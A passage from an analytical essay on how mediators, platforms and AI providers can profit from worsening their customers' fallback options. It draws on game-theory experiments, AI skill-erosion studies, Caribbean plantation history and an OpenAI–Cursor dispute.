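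With the *Pareto Mediator*, each player submits the move it would have made and says whether it wants to join. The mediator calculates the payoffs from the submitted moves, then looks for moves that raise the total payoff of the players who join without leaving any of them worse off. In the prisoner's dilemma above, both players would submit "defect" and join, and the mediator would raise each player's payoff from 1 to 3. If only one of two players joins, the mediator changes nothing, so it doesn't threaten to make the other player worse off for staying out. Joining is then never worse than making the same move alone.

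This guarantee is weaker with three or more players, where staying out is sometimes better. The Pareto Mediator's rule also protects only its members. It allows them to gain at an outsider's expense, although it isn't designed to harm outsiders.

McAleer and colleagues tested the mediators in random games, a partner-matching game, the restaurant game and a video game called Cleanup. In Cleanup, two agents collect apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river, and each can fire a beam that penalises the other. At the start of each round, an agent can let a mediator make all its moves for that round. The agents learned to join the Pareto Mediator every time, and their average and lowest rewards were both much higher than without a mediator.

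The agents never learned to join the Punishing Mediator. An agent that tried joining usually did so while the other was staying out, so the mediator spent the round attacking on its behalf and both agents earned little. The average reward was similar to that in the original game, but the worse-off agent did much worse than it would have without a mediator. However, these agents could discover the punishment only by experiencing it, and an agent that can read the mediator's rule beforehand might respond differently.

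McAleer and colleagues also used the restaurant game to test a platform that knows little about its users. They took Yelp ratings of Massachusetts restaurants and gave each simulated diner strong tastes that the platform could not see. The Pareto Mediator still outperformed both the Punishing Mediator and the original game. It also did much better than a planner that assigned everyone a restaurant, because diners who disliked the platform's choices could book for themselves.

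Ivanov and colleagues trained the mediator along with the agents. In one of their games, three players each decide whether to contribute one unit to a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. If all contribute, each gains 1. With no mediator, nobody contributes and everyone gains 0.

A mediator that maximises its members' total contributes whenever at least two players have joined. The third player then does best by staying out and collecting 4/3, while the two members get 1/3 each. Ivanov and colleagues' constrained mediator removes this advantage. In theory, it should contribute only 75% of the time when two players have joined, which cuts the outsider's expected gain to 1, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator contributed 77% of the time. Agents joined about 92% of the time, compared with 66% for the unconstrained mediator, and average reward rose from 0.65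 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 10 players, average reward was 0.83 with the constrained mediator and 0.005 with the unconstrained one.

Ivanov and colleagues stress that their mediator does not punish outsiders and that the members just cooperate less often when someone is missing. The numbers support this, since an outsider who gets 1 is still better off than with no mediator. But the training objective subtracts outsiders' rewards, multiplied by a weight (a Lagrange multiplier) that grows as long as outsiders do better than they would by joining. Nothing in the objective prevents the mediator from pushing outsiders' payoffs below what they would get without a mediator.

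Another of their games shows how this could matter even without a fee. Two players get 1 each if both defect and 2 each if both cooperate, but the second player can also sacrifice its own payoff, which gives the first player 5 and itself 0. The sacrifice gives the highest total, but a second player who expected it every time would stay out and get 1. The best mediator that both players will join chooses cooperation half the time and the sacrifice half the time. The first player then averages 3.5 and the second player 1, for a total of 4.5. The trained mediator reached about 4.35.

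No threat in this game can push the second player below 1. If the mediator could threaten to hold that player to 0, it could choose the sacrifice every time and raise the total to 5. The second player would lose 1 and the first would gain 1.5. A well-meaning mediator would then have the same reason to worsen a fallback as the previous section's mediator, which maximises total benefit.

### Language models that design their own mediators

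Language models can read a mediator's rule before they decide whether to join. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had six models released by the end of 2025 play four games in which selfish play leaves everyone worse off. The prompts told each model to maximise its own points. In the version with mediation, each player proposed a mediator by listing what the mediator would do for each possible number of members. The players then voted on the proposals and decided whether to join the winning mediator.

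Tewolde and colleagues scored the results on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The models averaged 0.07 without any mechanism and 0.70 with mediation. Contracts that let players pay each other for particular actions did slightly better, at 0.80. When the researchers simulated a population in which better-scoring models gradually replaced worse ones, the mediation score rose to 1.00. Much of the initial shortfall came from two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to join even when the winning mediator was good.

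Tewolde and colleagues don't count punishing designs separately, but their results imply a minimum share. In the prisoner's dilemma and a game about trusting another player with an investment, 80–89% of proposals made joining an equilibrium. In both games, this requires the mediator to defect when only one player has joined, because otherwise the other player would gain by staying out and exploiting that member. So at least 80% of proposals in these games punished a lone outsider. In the other two games, a public goods game and one where sellers undercut each other's prices, the share that made joining an equilibrium was about 22% lower.

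All of these were restoring threats. Nothing harsher was possible, because a player's minmax payoff in each of the four games equals its payoff when everyone defects. The benchmark also has no provider that collects a fee. It shows that language models readily design and accept threats that make cooperation possible, but it does not test whether they would propose a worsening threat or pay a mediator that made one. As in the worked example, universal defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism that Tewolde and colleagues tested.

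### Sellers who set the cost of refusing

Economists have mainly used sales to study threats against those who stay out. Jehiel, Moldovanu and Stacchetti considered auctions in which a buyer cares who else might get the good, with Ukraine's nuclear arsenal as their example. They showed that the seller may earn most by keeping the good and charging the buyers anyway, as *Selling Information in Competitive Environments* (Bonatti, Dahleh and colleagues, 2022) recounts.

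Suppose a missile is worth 10 to whichever of two countries gets it, and the other country then loses 15. The seller asks each country for 14 to keep the missile in storage. If only one refuses, the seller promises to give the missile to the other for free. A country that refuses alone loses 15, so both pay. An agreement to refuse together wouldn't hold, because each country would do better by accepting alone and getting the missile free. The seller collects 28 and keeps the missile, and each country is 14 worse off than if the missile had never existed.

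Bonatti and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a platform that sells competing merchants information about which product a customer wants. If one merchant refuses to buy, the platform can punish it by giving its rivals the best possible information. The platform's control is only partial, since the merchant can still compete using what it already knows.

In a simplified version with two merchants, the customer is equally likely to want either of two products. A merchant earns 1 by offering the right one and loses $\alpha$ if its rival does so, where $\alpha$ measures how fiercely they compete. Without the platform, each is right half the time and earns $(1-\alpha)/2$ on average. A merchant that refuses alone faces a fully informed rival and earns $1/2 - \alpha$. The room for a worsening threat is the difference, $\alpha/2$. If the platform knows the merchants' profits (in the paper they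 are private), the payoffs per merchant are:

| $\alpha$ | No platform | Refusing alone | Highest fee | After paying the fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | −1.5 |

When $\alpha$ is 0, the merchants don't compete, so the platform gains nothing from coercion and can charge only what the information is worth. When $\alpha$ is 1, each merchant's gain from being informed cancels out its rival's, so the information is worth nothing to the pair, yet each still pays 0.5 for it. When $\alpha$ is 2, the platform earns most by giving useful information to neither merchant, and each pays 1 to keep it from the other. Bonatti and colleagues likewise find that a platform can charge some merchants who learn nothing useful.

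Whether this counts as degradation depends on how the platform treats the rival. When $\alpha$ is 2, the rival gets the information only if the first merchant refuses, so the platform is clearly changing its conduct to punish the refusal. When $\alpha$ is 1, the platform informs the rival whether or not the first merchant pays. A merchant that refuses is still worse off than if the platform did not exist, but the platform has only served a paying customer and could truthfully deny having threatened anyone.

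## Dependence that grows through use

A principal's fallback can also get worse without any threat. The dairy and the haulier no longer have their own planners, and every month with the mediator leaves them less able to manage without it. Without spending anything, a provider that lets this happen gets the same looser constraint as one that buys a freight broker to shut it down.

### How use weakens a fallback

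Skills fade when people stop practising them. The dairy's managers may no longer notice when a route wastes fuel, and anyone hired after the planners left has never drawn up a schedule. The provider could slow this by having the system explain its plans, or by asking managers to sketch a schedule before they see the system's version. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, points out that major AI services already offer learning modes, such as ChatGPT's Study Mode. But explanations take time to read, and most customers pay for finished schedules. A dairy that can still plan well can also more easily refuse a higher fee.

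Records and procedures can come to depend on one system. After two years, the mediator holds every route, rate and exception in its own format, and both firms have rewritten their working instructions around its output. A firm that leaves has to rebuild much of this. The provider could offer exports that other software can read, document its scheduling rules, and let departing customers run two systems side by side for a month. These measures cost money and mainly benefit customers who leave and the rivals they move to.

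Alternatives outside the two firms need customers too. If most firms in the region move to the mediator, freight brokers close, consultants find other work and rival scheduling services stop investing. The provider could send brokers the jobs it handles badly, or pay outside experts to check its schedules, but it would be spending money to keep competitors in business. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, argue that specialised AI systems have declined as general-purpose chatbots have come to dominate. If so, users have fewer alternatives even among AI products.

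A rival can survive competition with an AI platform and still become a much weaker fallback for users. *Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a content firm that competes with an AI platform for users. In one example, the platform would buy all its data from outside experts and take every user if it had no deal with the firm. The firm does better by paying the platform to accept 68% of the firm's own data. The platform then buys nothing from the experts, and the firm keeps 32% of the users.

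### Two years with one provider

In the earlier example, sharing the mediator is worth 100 a year, A and B each have a fallback worth 30, and the provider charges 40. If the provider does nothing to A's alternatives but a year of use lowers A's fallback to 10, A will accept 10 in year two, so the fee rises to 60.

If A sees this coming, it will ask for more at the start. A would get 60 by staying out for both years. If it joins, it will get only 10 in year two, so it needs 50 in year one, which is 20 more than before. That leaves a first-year fee of 20. With the second-year fee of 60, the total is 80, the same as if A's fallback had stayed at 30.

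The provider would lose money by speeding up the erosion. With the earlier cost function, $g^2/40$, it could spend 2.5 to lower A's fallback by another 10, to zero. The second fee would rise to 70, but A would demand another 10 in advance, so the first fee would fall to 10. The fees would still total 80, so the provider would be 2.5 worse off.

| | A keeps (year 1 / year 2) | Fees (year 1 / year 2) | Total fees |
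|---|---|---|---|
| No erosion | 30 / 30 | 40 / 40 | 80 |
| Use erodes A's fallback, and A foresees it | 50 / 10 | 20 / 60 | 80 |
| Use erodes A's fallback, and A does not foresee it | 30 / 10 | 40 / 60 | 100 |
| A's fallback erodes even if A stays out | 30 / 10 | 40 / 60 | 100 |

Dependence lets the provider charge more later, but the provider gains overall only if principals don't foresee the loss from becoming dependent, the provider cannot make binding commitments, or a principal bears the loss whether or not it joins.

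If A doesn't foresee the loss, it accepts 30 in year one, and the provider collects 40 and then 60. The provider then profits from spending 2.5 to remove the rest of A's fallback, since this adds 10 to the second fee without lowering the first. Partial foresight protects A somewhat. If A expects its fallback to fall only to 20, it asks for 10 extra in year one, and the fees total 90 instead of 100. A firm can also fail to act on what its staff know, for example when the manager who signs the contract is responsible only for this year's costs.

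A provider that can't bind itself has an incentive to degrade A's fallback even when A foresees everything. Once A has paid the first fee, the provider profits by spending 2.5 to raise the second fee by 10, so A won't believe a promise not to do it. A therefore asks for 30 extra at the start. The provider makes 77.5 over the two years instead of 80, and A loses its fallback. A contract that fixed the fee at 40 for both years would prevent this, at least until renewal.

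A provider that can commit might pay to protect A's fallback. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the mediator is unavailable in year two, so that A and B must use their fallbacks. If A's fallback drops to 10 and A foresees the drop, the provider expects to collect 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74. If A's fallback stays at 30, the provider expects to collect 40 + 0.9 × 40 = 76. It would therefore pay up to 2 to keep A's planners in practice.

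Foresight doesn't help A if its fallback gets worse whether or not it joins. A would get 30 in year one and 10 in year two by staying out, so it accepts the same amounts from the provider. The provider's fees are 40 and 60 even though A predicted the decline.

This can happen when many customers share an alternative. Suppose a thousand firms like A rely on one freight broker, and each firm's fallback falls by 20 if they all leave. One firm's departure might lower every firm's fallback by 0.02. A firm that joins the mediator asks for only 0.02 to make up for its own loss, although its departure lowers the group's fallbacks by a total of 20.

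### Low prices first, high prices later

In the 1980s, the economist Paul Klemperer analysed a similar pricing pattern. When customers find it costly to change supplier, companies offer low prices to win them and charge high prices once they are unlikely to leave. The cable network's introductory discount, described earlier, is an example.

One can't tell from a low first price whether customers lose overall. In the two-year example, the discount of 20 exactly compensates a foresighted A for the later increase. Competition can have a similar effect even if A doesn't foresee the increase, because providers competing for the first contract can each afford to give up some of the 60 they expect to collect later. Customers are most exposed when they don't foresee the increase and have only one provider to choose from at the start.

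Klemperer also found that competition for new customers can weaken when those customers think ahead. They realise that a company that wins many customers with a discount will have more reason to raise its price once those customers can't easily leave, so they respond less to the discount.

With AI, a low price may also speed up the erosion by leading customers to use the system more and practice less. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, a 2026 experiment, participants solved logic puzzles without AI, then with AI help available on request, and then without it again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. But they had chosen to ask, so the comparison doesn't establish that cheaper access caused the weaker results.

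### Forums that thin out as users leave

A fallback such as a question-and-answer forum can get worse even for people who keep using it. A forum works because many people ask and answer questions there, so each user who switches to an AI system makes the forum slightly less useful for everyone else. Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) note in *From Competition to Collaboration* that posts on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, dropped sharply after ChatGPT's release.

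Taitler and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Braess's Paradox of Generative AI*, model users who choose in each round between an AI system and a forum. The system's answers get worse as its training data ages, and the forum gets worse as users leave it. The provider decides when to pay for retraining. Users tend to pick whichever option served them better in the previous round. The title refers to Dietrich Braess's 1968 finding that adding a road to a network can make journeys longer. Taitler and Ben-Porat find that adding an AI system can similarly leave all users worse off, even though it serves them better than the forum just after training.

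An extreme case shows why. Suppose the forum is worth 1 per round to each user if everyone uses it and nothing if it is empty. The AI system is worth 3 just after training and loses half its value every round. If everyone starts with the AI system and always chooses whichever option was better last time, nobody ever goes back, because even an outdated system is worth more than an empty forum. The provider therefore has no reason to retrain it. Over ten rounds each user gets about 6, compared with 10 if everyone had used the forum.

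Even a user who predicted all of this couldn't escape alone, because they would gain nothing by returning to a forum no one else uses. In the fee examples, a weaker fallback lets the provider charge more. Here it lets the provider reduce quality instead. Taitler and Ben-Porat write that the system "need not train much" to keep its users.

The harm isn't inevitable. In the paper's main example, some users always try the other option, so the forum never empties completely. The provider earns most by retraining in 7 of 20 rounds, and that schedule leaves users better off than they would be with the forum alone. If the provider trained the system only once, at the start, users would be ahead through the sixth round and behind after that.

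The outcome can depend heavily on how many users the system starts with. In another example where the provider doesn't retrain, a system that starts with 70% of users loses nearly all of them, while one that starts with 80% still has most users after ten rounds. A provider in that position could gain a lot from a free trial that brought in the last few users needed to empty the forum.

A regulator could limit how long a provider waits between retrainings. Taitler and Ben-Porat derive a limit that guarantees users are at least as well off as they would be if the AI system didn't exist. To apply it, the regulator needs to know when the provider retrains, how much users value each option and how strongly they respond to differences in value, but not how many people use the system.

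In this model the forum is passive, and the provider doesn't need it. Real providers train their models on what people write in forums, so they have some reason to keep forums active. Fono and colleagues propose that a provider send a forum the questions its system can't answer. The forum would publish some of them, its members would answer, and the provider would get new training data without either side paying the other.

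The simulation of this exchange used 396,408 questions from five Stack Exchange communities, which belong to the same network as Stack Overflow. Each week the provider could propose up to 100 questions and the forum could publish up to 50. A question's value to the provider was measured by how badly a language model predicted its text, and its value to the forum by how many views it got.

The questions the models were least certain about tended to get slightly fewer views. With two of the three models tested, a provider that simply sent those questions left the forum with fewer views than if it had sent questions at random. When the provider learned which questions the forum would accept, each side got about half or more of what Fono and colleagues estimate it could get with full cooperation.

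The provider therefore has a reason to keep a forum alive, but only as a source of training data. That reason disappears if the provider can get equally good data elsewhere, such as by paying experts. The exchange also doesn't reward the provider for keeping the forum good enough for users to return to.

### Experiments on lost skills

The most direct evidence about whether people lose skills they already had comes from colonoscopy, where some clinics use AI to mark suspected polyps on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI in the three months before their centres introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of the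 795 procedures before and 22.4% of the 648 after.

If a fallback worth 30 fell in the same proportion, it would be worth about 24, a much smaller loss than in the two-year example. But the result surprised the researchers themselves. They told GI & Hepatology News that they had thought there might be a small effect, and that the size of the drop was especially notable because every doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. If specialists who study the question underestimate the loss, many customers probably will too.

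Fortune (2025) reports that Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, suspects that over-reliance on AI was part of the cause. The study's design can't confirm this, since the patients or the season may also have differed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges similar caution in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025).

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. They counted how often each doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

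| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

In the Norwegian trial, AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Neither their results nor the experienced doctors' results differed significantly between the periods before and after AI. The trial was also large enough to make a big loss unlikely. In the Polish study, the odds of finding an adenoma after the introduction of AI were 0.69 times what they had been. The Norwegian trial's 95% confidence interval for the experienced doctors ran from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a drop of that size. However, the Polish estimate is uncertain, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, and the two studies measured different things. Some of the inexperienced Norwegian doctors also did very few procedures in the last phase.

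AI may even strengthen people's fallback when it helps them learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI did better on quality measures in their later colonoscopies. But this is weak evidence because the study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

People who use an AI can also fail to acquire the skills they would need to work without it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned software developers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. According to Anthropic's account of the experiment, the 52 participants were mostly junior engineers. Those with AI averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without it (Cohen's d = 0.738, a fairly large effect). The AI group finished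 about two minutes faster, but this difference wasn't statistically significant. The biggest gap in quiz scores was on debugging, which a firm would need to maintain its code without the assistant.

Quiz scores seemed to depend on how developers used the assistant. The four who left all the coding to it averaged 39%, while the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65%. These groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own approach. The quiz came just after the task, so it doesn't show whether the gap would last or how quickly the weaker group could catch up.

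Trials with students have found similar results. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had about 1,000 high-school students practise mathematics either with unrestricted access to GPT-4 or without it. According to *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), the students with access did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. Adding tutoring guardrails to the chatbot reduced this harm, so a provider's design choices can affect how much skill its users keep. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) found that students in a course on mathematical proofs got higher homework marks if they had earlier access to AI, but the two groups didn't differ significantly on an exam without AI.

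Even a short session with an AI assistant can make people perform worse once it is removed. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 participants. In one, participants worked on fractions for about 15 minutes, and some had GPT-5 in a sidebar. When the researchers removed it without warning, those participants solved 71% of the remaining problems, compared with 77% for the others (d = −0.20). The gap was larger in an earlier version of the trial (57% against 74%), but its rules for excluding participants probably removed more weak solvers from the group without AI.

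In the AI group, the 61% who said they mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems. Those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. Participants' pay did not depend on how many problems they solved, so reduced effort may explain part of the loss. A firm with money at stake might try harder when its mediator fails.

None of these experiments included a provider that stood to gain from weaker skills, so they don't test intent. They also measure only individuals. The dairy's fallback depends partly on whether it can hire someone who still knows how to plan, so skill loss across the profession matters more than loss in any one firm. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) comes closer to that scale by following 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest site, from 2018 to 2025. Signs that users were substituting AI for practice correlated with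 slower skill growth, except among users linked to elite international competitions. The study doesn't establish that the substitution caused the slower growth.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is hard to get. Experiments can measure skill, but only in small groups. Companies' usage data cover many more people but don't record what those people can do without AI. The paper doesn't claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

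### When reliance follows performance

These experiments can't show whether reliance levels off or keeps growing. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model the long run. Write $\theta$ for a user's skill and $\theta_a$ for the AI's, both between 0 and 1, and $p$ for the share of tasks that the user delegates. These change over time as follows:

$$\dot\theta = \theta(1-\theta)\big[(1-p)(1-\theta) - \Delta p\,\theta\big],$$

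$$\dot p = \kappa\, p(1-p)\big[(1-\theta)^2 - (1-\theta_a)^2\big].$$

Users' skill grows when they do tasks themselves and decays, at a rate set by $\Delta$, when they delegate them. Users delegate more when the AI's expected loss, $(1-\theta_a)^2$, is below their own, $(1-\theta)^2$, and less when it is above. The constant $\kappa$ sets how quickly they adjust.

If users always delegated the same share $p$ of tasks, their skill would settle at a single level, $(1-p)/(1-p+\Delta p)$. With $\Delta = 2$, someone who delegated half of them would end up with a skill of 1/3. But when delegation responds to performance, there are two stable outcomes. Users either go back to doing everything themselves and reach full skill, or delegate everything and lose their skill completely. Two people who start with almost the same skill and habits can end up at opposite extremes.

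A better AI system pushes more users towards losing their skill. For a user exactly as skilled as the AI, the tipping point is

$$p = \frac{1-\theta_a}{1-(1-\Delta)\theta_a}.$$

With $\Delta = 2$ and a skill of 0.5 for both, a user who starts by delegating more than a third of the tasks ends up delegating all of them. With a skill of 0.8 for both, the threshold is 11%. A provider can therefore weaken its customers' fallbacks by improving its product, which would not usually be called degradation.

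In the model, users who start out less skilled than the AI may do better with it at first, but eventually they do worse than if they had never used it. This depends on the assumption that people who keep practising eventually reach perfect performance, while the AI stays below it. If the AI were better than any person could become, delegating everything wouldn't reduce performance. But users would still lose their fallback, so a provider could charge them more.

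Huang and Vishnoi intend the model only to describe general patterns and haven't fitted it to real users. The model also assumes that users respond to current performance without considering their future skill. This lack of foresight lets the provider profit in the two-year example, but a model that assumes it can't show how common it is.

Under this model, a provider could help more users keep their skills by encouraging them to practise before they come to rely on the system. Exaggerating the system's abilities would have the opposite effect, because users who overestimate it delegate more. Letting users learn from the AI's work would leave them with some skill even if they delegated everything, but it wouldn't remove the low-skill outcome.

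*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that people would lose skills even if a far more capable AI acted in their best interests, because deciding for themselves would only bring worse results. The argument concerns a hypothetical system and isn't evidence about current ones. But even well-meaning providers would face this problem, since preserving a customer's skills may require withholding help that the customer wants and would pay for.

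## What employers and AI companies have done to alternatives

Caribbean sugar planters stood to gain when their workers' alternatives got worse, and they worked hard to make that happen.

Slaves in the British West Indies became free on 1 August 1838. In many colonies at least half of them had left the plantations by early autumn, and many hoped to farm for themselves. Wages jumped and stayed high until about 1845, but by 1848 they had fallen back to their old level. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2015) attributes the fall to laws, courts and police that the planters largely controlled.

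### How planters made independent farming harder

Colonial governments kept public land off the market, priced it high or sold it only in large lots. The Crown owned 83% of Trinidad and held that land back until many indentured labourers had arrived from India. Taxes also favoured plantations. *The Rents From Trade and Coercive Institutions* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2016), another version of the study, reports that a farmer with five acres could owe more tax than a planter with 500. After 1869, Jamaica repossessed 18,000 acres of small farms for unpaid taxes.

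Every colony repeatedly tightened its laws against trespass and vagrancy. Local magistrates, many of them former plantation overseers, treated trespass as theft, so a worker could go to jail for entering an abandoned estate. Workers who stayed on a plantation often lived in a cottage there and grew food beside it. If they left mid-season or refused the long harvest hours, the planter could evict them and destroy their crops.

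Most of these measures made leaving a plantation worse without changing how planters treated those who stayed. One reason for this choice, according to Carvalho and Dippel, is that abolitionists in London were watching conditions on the plantations.

Planters could also limit workers' alternatives by withholding public investment. Olivier (2018), a doctoral thesis, finds that public investment in Jamaica rose significantly after 1866, when direct Crown rule replaced the planters' assembly. It argues that planters had manipulated investment to influence wages.

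Planters often bargained separately with their own workers, but a law against squatting weakened every worker's position at once, so no single planter had to dominate the labour market. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, each employer pays for its own coercion, whereas the planters coerced workers collectively through the state.

### What happened when planters lost power

By 1913 sugar sold for a quarter of its 1838 price. Dippel and colleagues find no correlation between sugar prices and wages, although cheaper sugar should have lowered wages. They argue that low prices also weakened the planters. As estates closed, the remaining planters had less money and influence to keep people off the land, so independent farming became easier and wages rose.

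To separate these effects, the 2015 version follows 14 colonies through the annual reports that they sent to London. It measures planters' power by sugar's share of exports, and coercion by the number of people imprisoned relative to population. The regressions compare each colony with itself over time. They imply the following changes between 1838 and 1913, where 0.1 in the wage columns means roughly 10%:

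| Colonies | Wage effect of cheaper sugar | Wage effect of weaker planters | Net wage effect | Imprisonment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed in sugar | −0.24 | 0 | −0.24 | 0 |
| Sugar's share fell by about half | −0.24 | +0.24 | 0 | −29% |
| Left sugar entirely | −0.24 | +0.44 | +0.20 | −54% |

Imprisonment is a rough measure of coercion because it mainly reflects the laws against squatting but also includes people jailed for ordinary crimes. In Grenada, about two-thirds of court cases between 1850 and 1890 involved coercion of this kind, and Dippel and colleagues think other colonies were similar.

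A colony might also have left sugar for a reason that itself raised wages, so the researchers look for differences between islands that the labour market did not cause. *Labour coercion and outside options*, their summary of the work on VoxEU, compares two neighbours. All of Barbados is suitable for sugar, and plantations owned over 95% of its land. On St Vincent, sugar grew in a ring along the coast, and 70% of the island was public land. The hills of St Vincent gave workers an alternative to the plantations only after 1838, because slaves could not settle there.

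But spare land could raise wages directly, even if no one tried to keep workers off it. The 2016 version partly answers this by combining the amount of uncultivated land with British naval spending. Planters relied on the navy to put down revolts, and its spending in the Caribbean fell from £600,000 in 1838 to £200,000 by 1870. The amount of spare land can't explain why wages changed as the navy withdrew.

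Hurricanes provide another check because they wrecked plantations regardless of what was happening to wages. In the Virgin Islands, where hurricanes helped end sugar exports, wages rose about 2.7-fold relative to those in Barbados within 20 years, even though ruined plantations hire fewer people, which should push wages down.

The estimated effect differs between versions of the study. The 2015 regression implies that leaving sugar entirely raised wages by about 55%, before subtracting the effect of lower prices. In the 2016 version, a complete collapse of the plantations would have doubled wages and halved imprisonment. VoxEU reports that halving the plantations' economic power raised wages by 60%, and that coercion can explain about three-quarters of the plantations' effect on wages. The published version, *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler, 2020), also concludes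 that reduced coercion can statistically explain most of the wage increase.

Evidence from geography and hurricanes helps show that weaker plantations led to higher wages, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from less coercion rather than other changes on the same islands.

Plantation crops had shrunk to about a quarter of Grenada's exports by 1913, and wages there rose 38% more over the period than in Barbados, where plantations still dominated, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *An Early Episode of How Corporate Profits Shaped Labor Markets*. But Grenada also had excellent land for cocoa, so its small farmers may have done well partly because they had a better crop.

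### Fines for hiring away workers

Planters in the American South targeted a different alternative, job offers from other employers. After the Civil War, most southern states made it a crime for an employer to hire away a worker under contract to another. *Recruitment Restrictions and Labor Markets* (Naidu, 2010) studies changes in the fines for this offence, known as enticement, between 1875 and 1930.

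Alabama's Supreme Court ruled that employers could be guilty even if they didn't know about a worker's earlier contract, so hiring any farm worker carried some risk. In 1911 a Black worker named John Bridges quit after a dispute over wages. His former employer followed him from job to job, threatening to take each new employer to court.

Naidu estimates that raising the fine by 13 dollars, or about 10%, made Black sharecroppers 12% less likely to move. It also cut daily farm wages by about one cent and lowered Black workers' return from experience by 0.6% a year. The estimate for moves comes from 172 Black tenants in a single Arkansas county, where the fine changed only twice, so other events at the same time could have affected it. The wage estimate draws on many states and years.

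Day labourers were not tied to a season-long contract, so the fines didn't directly restrict offers to them. Naidu's explanation for their lower wages is that the fines made sharecropping, their main alternative, less attractive by making sharecropping contracts harder to leave.

### A test for degradation

A landowner who evicts a squatter may want cheaper labour or may just want the land back. The earlier rough test for degradation can separate such motives if it is framed as whether the act would have been profitable had it left everyone's alternatives untouched. Antitrust lawyers use a similar "no economic sense" test to judge whether conduct would be worth its cost if it did not weaken competition.

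Write $D$ for what the act earns after costs, leaving out any gain from weaker alternatives, and $G$ for that gain. The act pays if

$$D + G > 0.$$

If $D$ is negative, it pays only because it weakens alternatives.

Suppose a provider spends 3 a year on an export tool. Removing the tool would lose it 5 in sales to cautious customers but let it charge existing customers 10 more. Then $D$ is 3 − 5 = −2 and $G$ is 10, so the provider removes the tool only because doing so traps customers. If the tool cost 6 a year, $D$ would be 1, and the provider could truthfully claim that it would have dropped the tool anyway, though customers would lose just as much. The test helps identify a motive, but an act that passes it can still harm customers.

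Keeping public land idle in Trinidad meant forgoing money from sales, and it is hard to see what planters gained except cheaper labour. The enticement fines are a less clear case, because a planter who depends on workers at harvest has a reason besides cheaper labour to want them to stay until it is over. Naidu notes that in some economic models such laws let workers make a binding promise to stay. Applying the test would require knowing what that promise was worth to planters apart from the lower wages.

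### OpenAI and Cursor

Neither OpenAI nor Meta was mediating between parties in the disputes that follow, but each controlled something that customers could fall back on.

Cursor is a coding tool that lets programmers choose between AI models from several companies. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November and would not provide future models, including Astra. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* explains that OpenAI could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It cites a broken contract at Twitter after Elon Musk bought the company, and Musk's admission under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI's contract with Cursor gave it only a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership,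 and OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed.

AI Central's *Access Revoked* instead describes the decision as the latest exchange in the rivalry between Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, responded that his company had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*.

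OpenAI also sells its own coding tools. Cursor is a convenient fallback for programmers who use those tools, because they can switch to it and keep using OpenAI's models. Cutting off Cursor's access to the models would weaken that fallback and could help OpenAI keep those programmers as customers.

The cutoff could have benefited OpenAI even if it did not affect programmers' choices. AI Central reports that Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had used OpenAI's models to generate training data. Preventing such use could be worth more to OpenAI than the revenue from Cursor.

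The gain from weaker alternatives was probably small. OpenAI's models handled only about 5% of Cursor's user traffic, according to Truell. Cursor also had its own recent model, Grok 4.5, which it had released with SpaceX's AI division in July (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition*). Programmers could still have used OpenAI's models in Cursor by paying OpenAI directly or going through a cloud company. That would have reduced the cutoff's effect, but it also raises the question of how well the cutoff would have kept OpenAI's outputs away from SpaceX.

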